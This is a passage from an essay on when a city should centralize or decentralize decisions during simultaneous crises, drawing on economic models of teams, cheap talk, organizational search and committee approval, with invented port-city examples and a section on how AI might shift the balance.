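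A city can imitate this without a market. The mayor's office could announce that a generator is worth using this week only where it prevents at least five illnesses a day. A clinic that would prevent only two a day with one then knows not to ask. If the figure is about right, this deals with shared-resource dependence with very little communication. The shelter problem remains, because the flood agency can't tell from the scarcity of generators how the infection will spread in forty schools.

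### Would AI raise the centre's capacity?

Hayek's argument depends on what people can transmit, and the other models depend on how fast they can calculate. AI may change both. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it makes centralization more efficient in two ways. AI can turn tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, into data and models that headquarters can copy. It also lets headquarters consider more units at once.

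Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers. It asks who should own the local assets, given that ownership affects how much effort each person puts into making them productive. When the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, the managers should own the assets. When it can, central ownership is better if

*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *λ* is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, *K* is the number of units headquarters can process, and *α* is the share of that value, before multiplication, that a manager can realize alone. With six units and *α* at 0.5, the condition requires *λ* to be above 5.1 if headquarters can process only two units, but the threshold falls to 1.7 if AI allows it to process all six. Central ownership may still be better below these thresholds, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

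This supports the direction of their argument more than any particular effect size. A mayor who takes charge of three agencies for a week doesn't come to own their equipment and hardly changes how much anyone has invested in learning the job. The model also has no delays and assumes that coordination multiplies value by the same factor whichever units headquarters combines.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples of centralization come mostly from retail. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to prescribe when each shop should mix dough, bake and call in extra staff. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. In both companies many shops made similar decisions every day, so headquarters had plenty of data about each kind of decision. A flood, a blackout and an outbreak in the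 same week provide much less data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods. They also think rare cases and signals that only people on the spot can perceive still favour local decisions, though they expect AI to handle more and more of them.

Better AI at headquarters doesn't help with facts that nobody has recorded. If there is no camera at the depot's back gate, the mayor's system will list the generator as available until the clerk reports that it is trapped. Better AI also doesn't settle the disagreements Daft and Lengel described about what the problem is. An AI system might help people reach a shared view, but that is a different job from processing more reports.

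People may also withhold or distort information. An agency that wants generators has a reason to exaggerate its needs, an incentive that economic models of centralization analyze in detail. *Hivemind* (2026) suggests that when a central AI system stores employees' knowledge and makes every contribution visible and searchable, people may share less of their most useful knowledge. The paper leaves this hypothesis for future testing, but it is plausible. A pump operator who had skipped an inspection, for example, would have reason to avoid a recorded conversation about it.

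Knowledge can also move outward from the centre. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A restaurant owner with good AI could do the demand forecasting and stock planning that once needed a large company. In the port city, a pump crew with an AI model of the power network could work out which pumps will lose electricity next, so it would have fewer questions for the mayor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this but think that strong interdependence will still favour the centre. Goldfarb's argument depends on AI being widely available, so a city that buys a system only for the mayor's office shouldn't expect this result.

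The effect may reverse as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamas, 2024) models firms in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass exceptional ones to more knowledgeable solvers, much as in Galbraith's hierarchy. In this model, basic autonomous AI moves people into specialized problem solving and makes firms less decentralized, while advanced autonomous AI moves people into routine work and makes firms larger and more decentralized.

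AI may also give the centre more to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that machines can multiply the contingencies that other machines have to consider, but they don't measure how much. If each agency's AI revises its plan every hour instead of every day, two plans have many more chances to conflict. Suppose AI doubles the mayor's capacity to 20 exceptions a day. If exceptions also double, from 9 to 18, the average delay still falls from a day to half a day. At 19 exceptions the delay is a full day again, and at 20 or more the backlog keeps growing. These figures assume that the AI can settle exceptions itself. If the mayor has to approve every answer and can read only ten a day, the office's capacity is still ten.

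## When do economic models favour central decisions?

Even with unlimited time, a mayor's office would depend on what the agencies tell it, and each agency has reasons to slant its reports. Economists first studied organizations in which everyone wants the same thing and only communication is limited. They later studied organizations in which managers favour their own units and choose what to report.

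### Team theory

The economist Jacob Marschak began *team theory* in the 1950s, and he and Roy Radner wrote its standard treatment, *Economic Theory of Teams*, in 1972. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Because their interests are the same, team members have no reason to lie or protect a budget, but the team can still do badly because, for example, the flood agency may have to act without knowing what the health department has seen.

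In the theory as Garicano and Prat (2011) present it in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, each team member *i* sees a signal that depends on the state of the world, *x*, and follows a rule that turns the signal into an action, *aᵢ*. Everyone receives the same payoff, *ω*(*x*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*). The theorist finds the rules with the highest expected payoff for one pattern of signals, then does the same for other patterns and compares the results. Better information for one member can't lower the team's expected payoff, because the members share a goal and that member could always ignore the information. This isn't guaranteed when goals differ.

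Arrow (1982) points out in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that if information cost nothing to send, an organization could collect all of it in one place and calculate the best allocation at once. Arrow's example shows how well managers can do without sharing information. Each manager controls one resource and knows only its supply. A joint product needs one unit of every resource, and each resource also has a less valuable separate use. Arrow proves that the best rule is for every manager to contribute to the joint product up to the same ceiling and put the rest to its separate use.

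Suppose the port city wants to run clinics on boats. Each clinic-hour needs one nurse-hour from the health department and one boat-hour from the flood agency, and an hour of either is worth 0.3 clinic-hours if used elsewhere. On any morning each agency has between 0 and 200 hours to spare. Every amount is equally likely, and one agency's amount doesn't depend on the other's. The best ceiling on the hours each agency gives to the clinics is 80, where the gain from raising it equals the loss. Both agencies have more than 80 hours with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so raising the ceiling by an hour adds 0.36 clinic-hours on average. It also takes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 clinic-hours' worth of other work from each agency, or 0.36 in total.

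If the agencies never run a clinic, their hours are worth 60 clinic-hours on an average morning. The ceiling raises this to 74 without any communication that morning, and complete information would raise it to 87. A ceiling agreed beforehand therefore provides about half the gain that complete information would. Arrow also describes an intermediate arrangement in which the managers send the centre rough signals about their supplies and the centre sends back a revised ceiling. The centre issues only that number, and the managers still decide what to contribute.

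Team theory adds predictability to Thompson's grouping rule. Garicano and Prat describe Jacques Crémer's 1980 result that the best divisions are those that make transfers between divisions as predictable as possible. If the waterworks takes the same amount of fuel from the depot every day, the two can stay in separate divisions however large the amount, but they belong together if the amount changes unpredictably from hour to hour.

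The same survey reports Andrea Prat's finding that people whose actions complement each other should see the world in the same way, because their errors do less harm when they all make the same one. When actions substitute for each other, a mixture of views is better. This supports giving the pump crews and repair crews the same map, but three teams searching for the source of the infection may do better if each takes a different approach.

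Garicano and Prat see the theory's main weakness as its failure to specify information costs, which the theorist has to add from outside. The theory also makes the strong assumption that everyone shares the same goals. Groves observed that employees far down a hierarchy may pursue quite different goals from the organization's, particularly when its leaders can't monitor them.

### When managers favour their own units

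The business historian Alfred Chandler thought coordination required a managerial hierarchy, while Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, coordinated strong divisions through committees. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) uses a model to explain when each is right.

Two units each choose a number, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Each unit has an ideal choice, *θ*₁ or *θ*₂, that only its own manager knows. The payoffs are

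unit 1: −(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² − *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

unit 2: −(*d*₂ − *θ*₂)² − *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)².

The first term is the loss when a unit's choice doesn't suit its own conditions. The second is the loss when the two choices don't match, and *δ* measures how much matching matters compared with suiting local conditions.

For example, the power utility chooses when to supply rationed electricity to the docks, and the flood agency chooses when its pump crews work there. Each agency's best hour depends on the state of its own lines or drains and falls within six hours of noon. If the chosen hours differ, the pumps stand idle and the utility has to keep a damaged line running longer. *δ* is 1 if a one-hour gap between the chosen times harms each agency as much as being an hour from its own best time. In that case, if the utility's best hour is 2 p.m. and the flood agency's is 10 a.m., the best combination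 is 12:24 p.m. for the electricity and 11:36 a.m. for the pumps.

The model represents managers' bias toward their own unit by *λ*, which ranges from 1/2 to 1. Each manager maximizes *λ* times their own unit's payoff plus 1 − *λ* times the other unit's payoff. A manager weights the two units equally at *λ* = 1/2, gives their own unit three times the weight of the other at 0.75, and ignores the other unit at 1. Headquarters cares about the sum of the two payoffs but does not observe either *θ*.

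Under centralization, both managers report to headquarters, which makes both choices. Under decentralization, each manager sends the other one message, and then they make their own choices at the same time. Nobody can prove that a message is true or commit beforehand to a response. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

### Why coordination makes some reports worse

When *λ* = 0.75 and *δ* = 1, a utility manager whose best hour is 2 p.m. expects the mayor's office to pull the supply back toward noon, the flood agency's best hour on average. The manager therefore wants the office to believe that the best hour is 2:34. But the office expects exaggeration and won't take an exact time at face value.

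A rougher message can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the manager can report that the best hour is more than 2 hours 9 minutes after noon, or between 46 minutes and 2 hours 9 minutes after noon. The categories get finer and finer closer to noon, where the manager has little to gain by exaggerating.

The agencies tell each other even less. The utility manager wants the pump crews to come later, and the flood agency gives the utility's problems too little weight, so the manager would like the agency to believe the best hour is almost 3:30 p.m. The widest credible category now starts as early as 1:16 p.m.

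Let *b* be the fraction by which a manager would like to overstate the distance from noon. In the model,

to headquarters: *b* = (2*λ* − 1)*δ* / (*λ* + *δ*)

to the other unit: *b* = (2*λ* − 1)(*λ* + *δ*) / (*λ*(1 − *λ*) + *δ*).

The messages leave a share *S* = *b* / (3 + 4*b*) of the original uncertainty about each unit's conditions, measured as variance. If managers have any bias, *S* is smaller for reports to headquarters than for messages between managers, so headquarters can learn more about each unit than the other unit's manager can.

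When the need for coordination, *δ*, rises, managers exaggerate more to headquarters and less to each other. Headquarters cares more about matching the hours and gives less weight to what each manager says about local conditions. The managers expect this compromise, so they exaggerate more. When they talk to each other, a higher *δ* makes each more willing to move toward the other's hour, so each gains less by exaggerating. The table shows this for *λ* = 0.75, with the variances of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ adding up to 1. The losses are payoffs with the sign reversed.

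| *δ* | Uncertainty left after reports to headquarters | Uncertainty left after talk between units | Loss if headquarters decides | Loss if the units decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 16.6% | 0.158 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 12.4% | 0.441 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.3% | 0.537 | 0.539 |

Headquarters has a larger advantage at *δ* = 1 than at *δ* = 10. As *δ* grows without limit, both kinds of communication leave 10% of the uncertainty and both structures set the two hours at the same compromise, so it no longer matters who decides.

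### Where each structure wins, and by how much

The expected loss is a weighted average of the loss when the decision makers have full information, with weight 1 − *S*, and the loss when they receive no messages, with weight *S*. The formulas of Alonso and colleagues can be rearranged to give the following.

| Who decides | Loss with full information | Loss with no messages |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 2*δ* / (1 + 4*δ*) | 1 |
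| The units | 2*δ*(*λ*² + *δ*) / (*λ* + 2*δ*)² | *δ*(*δ* + 2*λ*²) / (*λ* + *δ*)² |

At *λ* = 0.75 and *δ* = 1, the first column is 0.400 for headquarters and 0.413 for the units, because biased managers decide slightly worse even when they know everything. The second column is 1 for headquarters and 0.694 for the units. Lost messages do less damage when the units decide, because each manager still knows the conditions in one unit exactly.

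According to Proposition 5 of the article, centralization performs better only when managers' bias toward their own unit (*λ*) and the need for coordination (*δ*) are both large enough. If *λ* is above 1/2 but below 17/28, or about 0.61, decentralization performs better at every positive finite *δ*. Managers at the upper end of that range give their own unit about one and a half times the weight of the other. Decentralization also performs better for any bias if *δ* is below about 0.19, based on the article's formulas. At *δ* = 1, centralization starts to perform better when *λ* reaches about 0.66.

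| *λ*, with *δ* = 1 | Payoff if headquarters decides | Payoff if the units decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.421 | −0.420 |
| 0.75 | −0.441 | −0.448 |
| 1 | −0.460 | −0.500 |

These gaps are very small. At *λ* = 0.6, the better structure reduces the loss by less than half a percent. Even when managers care nothing about the other unit, leaving the decisions to them raises the loss by only about 9%. Communication has a much larger effect. At *λ* = 0.75, two units that decide for themselves lose 0.694 without messages and 0.448 with them, a reduction more than 35 times the gap between the structures. If each agency chose its own best hour and ignored the other, the loss would be 2. So a mayor who gets the two agencies talking gets most of the benefit, whoever sets the hours.

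Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) introduces the model with the American dispute, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, over whether to appoint a single director of national intelligence. Supporters said the agencies needed better coordination. In the model, that need would not by itself justify a director, because the case also depends on how strongly each agency favours itself.

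Laboratory experiments have tested models of this kind, but Alonso and his co-authors knew of no statistical study that tested the models' predictions in firms. They offer two company histories instead. Before 1918, managers at General Motors received a fixed share of their own division's profits, and some could gain by acting against the corporation's interests. Sloan later created committees where the divisions' engineers exchanged information, and the company adopted a bonus plan that also rewarded managers for the whole company's profits. Sloan thought the bonus plan did almost as much as the committees to make decentralization work.

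BP's exploration business similarly split into almost 50 business units in the early 1990s, and their leaders at first concentrated on their own results. BP then formed groups for these leaders to exchange ideas, and began to promote people partly for helping other units. Both histories fit the prediction that successful decentralization needs managers who care about the whole company, but neither includes a comparable firm that centralized instead.

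A city can also change *λ*. If it could lower *λ* to 1/2, all the structures would perform equally well in the model. Firms stop short of this because managers who are rewarded for everyone's results have less reason to work hard on their own. That is probably a smaller problem in a one-week emergency, when agency heads hardly need bonuses to focus on their work, so the city would lose little by judging its agencies on total harm.

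### Unequal agencies

So far the two units have been alike and have acted at the same time. If the utility can instead fix its hour first, it stays closer to its own best time, because the flood agency will have to adjust. Knowing this, the flood agency has more reason to exaggerate beforehand. Centralization is then better for any bias once *δ* is high enough, although at any given *δ* decentralization is still better if the bias is small enough.

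Rantakari (2008), in *Governing Adaptation*, lets the need for coordination differ between units. An earlier version of the study, in Rantakari (2007), *Essays in Organizational Economics*, gives each unit a loss of

(1 − *r*)(its distance from its own ideal)² + *r*(the distance between the two choices)²,

where *r* runs from 0 to 1 and can be high for one unit and low for the other. Most of the analysis assumes that managers care only about their own unit. Besides full centralization and full decentralization, Rantakari considers giving headquarters one of the two decisions, or giving both decisions to one of the units.

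The waterworks can pump at almost any hour as long as the power is on, so its *r* is close to 1, while the utility's is low. The best arrangement is then to let the utility set both hours. The utility will ignore the waterworks' preferences, but the waterworks has hardly any preference except to match the utility's hour. This arrangement also means that nobody has to rely on an exaggerated report. Many emergency plans name a lead agency, and this result suggests choosing the one whose own constraints are hardest to change, which may not be the one that needs coordination most.

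When the asymmetry is less extreme, headquarters can do better by taking over only the utility's decision. The utility then can't pull both hours toward its own preference, and the waterworks still uses what it knows directly. Full centralization does best when both units' needs for coordination are moderate or high and fairly similar. Its advantage over full decentralization is again greatest when those needs are intermediate, and it disappears as coordination becomes the only thing that matters. As managers share more of each other's results, full centralization stops being the best choice before their interests fully align.

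Rantakari also finds that a manager may prefer not to listen. If the utility learns when the waterworks plans to pump, it will adjust somewhat, and the waterworks will expect this and hold out for more. By staying away from the meeting, the utility commits itself not to adjust. This can happen when coordination matters much more to the sender than to the receiver. An agency can therefore gain by avoiding information, which is never true in a team, so the mayor may have to make attendance compulsory even while leaving the decisions to the agencies.

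Agencies that work together for years differ from managers who meet once. In a later paper, Rantakari finds that authority beats decentralized coordination in lasting relationships when the parties are moderately patient and the person in charge isn't much worse at processing information. Part of the advantage is that the person in charge can control what subordinates know, so they can act together without learning enough to exploit one another.

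### Urgency

In the models above, both agencies always respond to the crisis, and the only uncertainty is what each will choose. A different failure occurs when either agency could do a job and each has to guess whether the other will. *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) argues that decentralization is good at finding somebody who can do the job cheaply, but leads to duplicated effort, delay or both. The paper concludes that decentralization is desirable when there is little urgency or a lot of private information, and that central choice is strictly better for urgent problems where private information matters less.

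Here is an example with invented figures. Floodwater cuts off a nursing home, and either the flood agency or the health department could evacuate it. The evacuation is worth 100. Each agency's cost is equally likely to be low or high, and only that agency knows which. The two agencies can't communicate. An agency evacuates the home at once if its cost is low, and otherwise it waits for the other. The mayor's office knows neither cost, so if it decides, it just names one agency.

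| Low and high cost | Average net benefit if the office names one | Average net benefit if the agencies decide, with no second chance |
|---|---|---|
| 35 and 45 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 and 60 | 60 | 55 |
| 5 and 75 | 60 | 70 |

When the agencies decide for themselves, there is a one-in-four chance that both go and a one-in-four chance that neither does. If their costs are nearly equal, the office loses little by choosing without knowing which is lower, and it avoids both failures. If the costs differ greatly, the office could send the agency with the much higher cost, so it is better to let the lower-cost agency volunteer.

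Suppose the residents can safely wait an hour, and the flood agency goes if it sees that nobody else has gone by then. With costs of 20 and 60, the average under decentralization rises from 55 to 65, so the agencies now do better than the office. With costs of 35 and 45, it rises only to 54, and the office still does better.

One telephone call would prevent most of these coordination problems, but Alonso and colleagues note that Bolton and Farrell's model rules out communication. Its result therefore applies best to the first minutes of an emergency or to a city whose networks are down. The result also requires an office that can answer quickly, which an office with a backlog can't do. Bolton and Farrell find that the coordination problems disappear as the number of potential responders becomes very large, provided everyone knows how costs are distributed. A boat captain has to guess whether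 one other captain will set out, but can predict fairly well how many out of a thousand will.

### Applying the models to simultaneous crises

To use these results, the mayor would need rough values for *δ*, *λ* and urgency. *δ* compares the harm from mismatched responses with the harm from responses that don't suit each crisis. It is close to zero for an outbreak and a blackout in different districts, and high if the evacuation route runs through the streets where crews are replacing power lines. A dispute over generators is a separate problem, because the agencies have to divide them rather than match their choices. For *λ*, the mayor could consider how many extra infections the head of the flood agency would accept to prevent one flood injury. At *λ* = 0.75, the head would accept up to three. Urgency is high if a second attempt would come too late.

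The model of Alonso and colleagues differs from a crisis in several ways, some of which favour the agencies. For example, it places no limit on headquarters' attention. At *λ* = 0.75 and *δ* = 1, headquarters is left with 6.9% of the original uncertainty, and it loses its advantage if that figure rises to 8%. A few late or misread reports could easily raise it that far. If managers care only about their own unit, the figure would have to rise from 10% to almost 17% before headquarters lost its advantage, so an overloaded headquarters would have more room for error.

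Headquarters is also unbiased in the model. The results are broadly the same for a mayor who cares somewhat more about one agency's crisis than another's, but they don't cover a mayor who mainly wants to appear decisive to the public.

Other assumptions make the centre look worse than it might be. One is that headquarters can't check what managers report. In an emergency, much of this information is easy to check, such as a flood gauge reading or a photograph of a broken pylon, so managers can't exaggerate it for long. It is still hard to check how tired the crews are or how long a repair will take. Another assumption is that headquarters can't commit in advance to a rule for using the reports. In models where it can, centralization is always at least as good as decentralization. A city can write such rules into an emergency plan, though its mayor may abandon them once casualties start to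 arrive.

The effects of two other simplifications are harder to predict. The model has only two units, whereas the port city has three agencies, and a message that reassures one may mislead another. Each manager also communicates only once. In cheap-talk models generally, more rounds of messages can make new outcomes possible, but nobody knows which sequence is best even in simple cases.

The assumption that everyone knows *δ* is the most doubtful one for a new kind of crisis. Communication between the units improves as *δ* rises because both managers see that they depend on each other and listen more carefully. A flood agency that doesn't know its pumps drain into the waterworks' intake has no reason to listen to the waterworks, even if *δ* is high.

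## Which structure does better when the right response is unknown?

In the economic models, the utility manager knows which hour suits the damaged lines, and the difficulty is getting that knowledge to those who need it. In a new kind of crisis, perhaps nobody knows what works. The agencies then have to try a response, look at the results and try another, and the best structure for sharing knowledge may not be the best one for this trial and error.

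### A landscape with many peaks

Researchers usually study this kind of search with the *NK model*, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed and which *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) calls a standard representation of organizational choice under interdependence. An organization makes *N* yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes an amount *c* that depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* other choices. Performance is the average contribution,

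*V* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *N*.

The computer draws the contributions at random, so nobody can work out in advance which combination is best. Researchers picture the combinations as places on a landscape, with performance as the height. A *local peak* is a combination that no single change can improve.

If *K* is 0, each choice has a better setting whatever the others are, so the organization can settle the choices one at a time and reach the best combination no matter who makes each choice. At the other extreme, every choice depends on all the others, so changing one redraws every contribution. Eight choices give 256 combinations, each with eight neighbours that differ from it in one choice. A combination is as likely as any of its eight neighbours to be the highest of the nine, so about one in nine, or 28 of the 256, is a local peak. An organization that improves one choice at a time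 will probably stop at one of the 27 peaks that aren't the best.

Partial interdependence can also produce many peaks. *When Does Design Thinking Work?* (2026) used 20 landscapes with 14 choices, each depending on one, two, four or six others. The landscapes had between 1 and 185 local peaks, with a median of 38. The pattern of interactions matters as well as their number. Rivkin and Siggelkow point out in *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* that the usual conclusion, that more interactions call for broader search, assumes this pattern stays the same.

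When several agencies are involved, it helps to distinguish dependencies within each agency from those between agencies, as *Conformity* (2025) does. For example, each choice a health department makes might depend on three of its other choices and on one choice by each of the other two agencies. Each choice would then have five dependencies, only two of which cross an agency boundary.

### Two agencies and four combinations

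Suppose the flood agency can open a bypass channel, which drains the low districts but sends water toward a substation. The power utility can build a barrier around the substation, which pushes water back into the low districts. Nobody knows what would happen if they did both. The water might pool between the channel and the barrier, or it might run out through an old dock. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100.

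| What the city does | Flood agency's score | Utility's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bypass only | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Barrier only | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| Both, if the water pools | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both, if the water runs out | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the mayor's office makes both choices, tries one change at a time and keeps only changes that raise the average, the city stays at 50. If the agencies decide for themselves, the flood agency opens the bypass to raise its own score to 70. That drops the utility to 20, so it builds the barrier. If the water pools, both agencies end up at 30, leaving the city worse off than before, even though each agency acted to raise its own score. Neither will undo its work, because doing so would lower its own score to 20. But if the water runs out through the dock, the agencies reach 80 with a combination that the mayor's office would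 never have tried.

The mayor's office could also take over after both agencies have acted. If the water has pooled, the office would close the bypass and then remove the barrier, raising the average from 30 to 45 and then back to 50. If the water has run out, the office would leave everything in place. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected final score is 50 when the mayor's office decides throughout, 55 when the agencies do, and 65 when the agencies decide first and the mayor's office takes over.

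A mayor who thought to make both changes together would also discover the dock. That is easy with two choices, but 14 choices give 91 pairs and 16,384 combinations.

### Separate first, together later

Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, simulated firms that decentralized temporarily and then reintegrated. When interactions were pervasive, this led to better long-term performance than either permanent structure, though it performed worse than central search in the short run. The best length for the decentralized phase tended to grow as interactions increased, which is surprising if one expects more interdependent units to need a common decision maker sooner.

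*Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) shows how the advantage changes over time. Each simulated firm had eight choices that all affected one another. One firm put all eight in a single department. A second split them between two departments, each of which adopted whatever improved its own four. A third split them for 50 periods and then merged the departments. All three started from the same random combination of choices and searched for 200 periods. The researchers repeated this on 1,000 landscapes.

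The single department led at first because it rejected changes that hurt the firm as a whole. The split firm later overtook it because its departments kept making changes after the single department had stopped at a local peak. But permanently separate departments may undo each other's changes forever, or ignore a change that would help the firm because it doesn't help the department that would have to make it. The firm that merged its departments avoided both problems and finished ahead of the other two.

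The sequence didn't always help. When the choices didn't interact, all three firms reached the best combination, and the split firm got there sooner because its departments tested changes at the same time. When a firm started close to the best combination, searching broadly moved it further away, and the firm with a single department did better. A city with a tested plan for a familiar kind of flood probably starts close to the best response, so it has little reason to let its agencies experiment.

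Rivkin and Siggelkow use the American broker Charles Schwab as a business example. In 1995 Schwab set up a separate online unit, which developed its own prices and software. It merged the unit back in 1998, keeping the unit's flat commissions but offering all customers Schwab's full service. This fits the model, but Schwab may simply have corrected a mistake. The fund manager Vanguard put its online business inside the existing firm from the start and also did well. Rivkin and Siggelkow think this was because Vanguard already dealt with customers directly and had less to change.

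Central review doesn't guarantee that the centre sees the useful options. In another set of simulations, two departments each sent their two favourite options to a chief executive, who picked the best combination for the firm. The firms did worse when department managers could examine more options. A manager who examined only one new option per period had to send it up, whether or not it suited the department. A manager who examined all four could send the two that suited the department best, and the chief executive never saw the others. Firms whose managers examined only one tried about twice as many combinations during the simulation. A flood agency with better planning software might therefore keep more options from the mayor, unless the mayor also asks to see the ones the agency rejected.

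These results also complicate Thompson's grouping rule. Rivkin and Siggelkow gave some firms a problem that divided into two independent halves. Thompson's rule would give each department one half. Firms did better in the long run when each department had part of both halves and a chief executive coordinated them, because each department's changes disturbed the other and kept it searching. Without the chief executive, the same overlap gave the worst result. Thompson's rule reduces the communication needed between departments, but it can also lead each department to stop searching at a mediocre answer.

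Rivkin and Siggelkow (2003) argue in *Balancing Search and Stability* that an organization has to search broadly for good sets of decisions and keep them once it finds them. Arrangements that encourage search usually make stabilizing arrangements more valuable. They also qualify the idea that oversight is less valuable when subordinates are capable and have firm-wide incentives.

### When conditions keep changing

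The benefits of broad search come late, so they depend on how long the problem stays the same. In *Speed and Search*, Siggelkow and Rivkin (2005) varied the complexity of a firm's environment and its turbulence, or how much it kept changing. Turbulent environments required quick improvement, complex ones required broad search, and environments that were both required a balance of the two.

In the bypass example, suppose each change takes a day and the mayor's office takes over on the third day. The expected score is 45 on the first day, 55 on the second and 62.5 on the third, compared with 50 every day if the mayor's office decides throughout. The agencies' search matches the mayor's office in total score after two days and is ahead from then on. If the river changes course every night and the agencies have to start again, their expected score stays at 45 a day, and the city does better with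 the mayor's office deciding throughout.

If the agencies' choices hardly interact, separate agencies do better when conditions are turbulent, because they can all improve at once. If the choices interact strongly and the situation changes quickly, central search makes faster early progress but may settle on a poor response.

These conclusions are about simulated organizations, and I know of no reason to expect their 50 periods to correspond to any particular number of days. A city that searches badly for a while in a real emergency may also lose lives, whereas a firm loses money. It would be safer for the city to search broadly in exercises before the flood season, and to start the emergency with a response that has already passed some tests.

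### Two kinds of mistake

In the simulations of firms above, managers correctly judge the options they examine but examine only nearby ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) study people who misjudge the projects they evaluate. In what they call a *hierarchy*, two evaluators must both approve a project, while in a *polyarchy* either can approve it alone. If each evaluator independently approves a project with probability *p*, it passes a hierarchy with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*).

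Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good actions and 30% of bad ones. The table shows what happens to 100 proposals of each kind. Net benefit is the number of good actions approved minus the number of bad ones approved, except where the heading indicates that one kind counts double. The table also includes a single evaluator and a committee of three for comparison.

| Who has to approve | Good actions taken | Bad actions taken | Net benefit | Net benefit if bad actions do double harm | Net benefit if good actions do double good |
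|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 64 | 9 | 55 | 46 | 119 |
| One evaluator | 80 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| Either of two | 96 | 51 | 45 | −6 | 141 |
| Two of three | 90 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 158 |

With two evaluators, the rules differ only in what happens to proposals with one approval and one rejection, of which 32 are good and 42 are bad. Letting either evaluator act is therefore better only if the gain from a good proposal is at least 1.3 times the loss from a bad one. If only a quarter of all proposals are good, the gain has to be at least 3.9 times the loss.

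The committee does well when the right response is unknown, but it needs a third evaluator and a meeting. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, determine a committee's best size and the level of agreement it should require by weighing the benefit of fewer mistakes against the cost of more evaluation.

Evaluators may also change their standards. An agency that can act alone knows that nobody will check its decision and that another agency may already have rejected the proposal. Sah and Stiglitz find that such evaluators should demand stronger evidence than those in a hierarchy. In one of their examples, this adjustment makes the polyarchy better when fewer than half the projects are good, which reverses the usual effect of more bad proposals. Agencies under pressure may not adjust this carefully, so the fixed percentages are still a reason to be cautious about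 letting every agency act alone.

Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy corresponds to a city where an agency proposes an action and the mayor must also approve it. A mayor who decides without consulting the agency is a single evaluator, so centralization adds caution only if it adds an independent check.

### Wrongful action and wrongful inaction

A missile crew needs two people to launch, but any passenger can pull a train's emergency brake, because an unnecessary launch is a catastrophe and an unnecessary stop only makes the passengers late.

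In the port city, wrongful action is worse than wrongful inaction when the action is hard to undo or can harm many people at once. Responders should therefore need a second approval before blowing up a levee to divert the flood, giving an untested drug to everyone in the shelters, or reconnecting a damaged line that could bring down the rest of the power network. Wrongful inaction is worse when harm grows quickly and the response takes few resources and can be reversed, as with closing a suspect well or telling people to boil their water. If infections double every two days, waiting two days for a second approval doubles the number of cases.

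One crisis usually includes actions of both kinds, so the city should set approval rules for each action. The flood agency might be allowed to evacuate a street alone but not to breach a levee. When crises interact, it also matters who gives the second approval. The flood agency may think cutting the power is safe, but the health department knows which patients depend on ventilators and may consider it dangerous.

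### When everyone makes the same mistake

A second approval helps only if the second evaluator can catch the first one's error. If the mayor's staff and the flood agency judge independently, requiring both to approve lets through 9% of bad actions. That rises to 19.5% if they share a judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise, and to 30% if they always judge alike. Agencies that work from the same map may all have the same wrong depth for a street.

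A single centre can repeat one mistake everywhere. Suppose 40 schools are sheltering evacuees, there are two ways to separate the sick, and anyone who chooses between them has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly. On average, 12 schools use the wrong method, whether the mayor's office chooses for all of them or each school chooses independently. But if the mayor's office chooses, there is a 30% chance that all 40 are wrong, while if the schools choose independently, the chance that more than 20 are wrong is well below 1%. If each school that uses the wrong method adds the same amount of harm, the city has no reason to prefer either arrangement. If the hospital can cope with outbreaks in only 20 schools, separate choices are much safer.

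Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find a similar pattern in appointments. Managers' quality varies more over time in a more centralized system, partly because a highly capable decision maker there strongly affects who else gets appointed.

Separate choices also let the schools compare results. Suppose the emergency lasts ten days and two days are enough to see which method works. If the mayor's office picks one method and never changes it, the schools use the right method for 280 of the 400 school-days on average. If they choose separately and all switch to the better method after two days, the average is 376. The mayor's office could get nearly as many, 360, by assigning each method to twenty schools and moving them all to the better one after two days. Assigning the methods at random would also make the comparison more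 reliable. The benefit comes from trying different methods, which a centre can order if it is willing to admit that it doesn't know which one is right.

Comparison also requires units with similar problems. If three agencies separately handle the flood, the blackout and the infection, their results don't show which flood response is best, because only one agency is responding to the flood. The results may also be noisy. *Cautious Exploitation* points out that even very effective processes sometimes produce disappointing outcomes, so one bad night in one school is weak evidence against its method.

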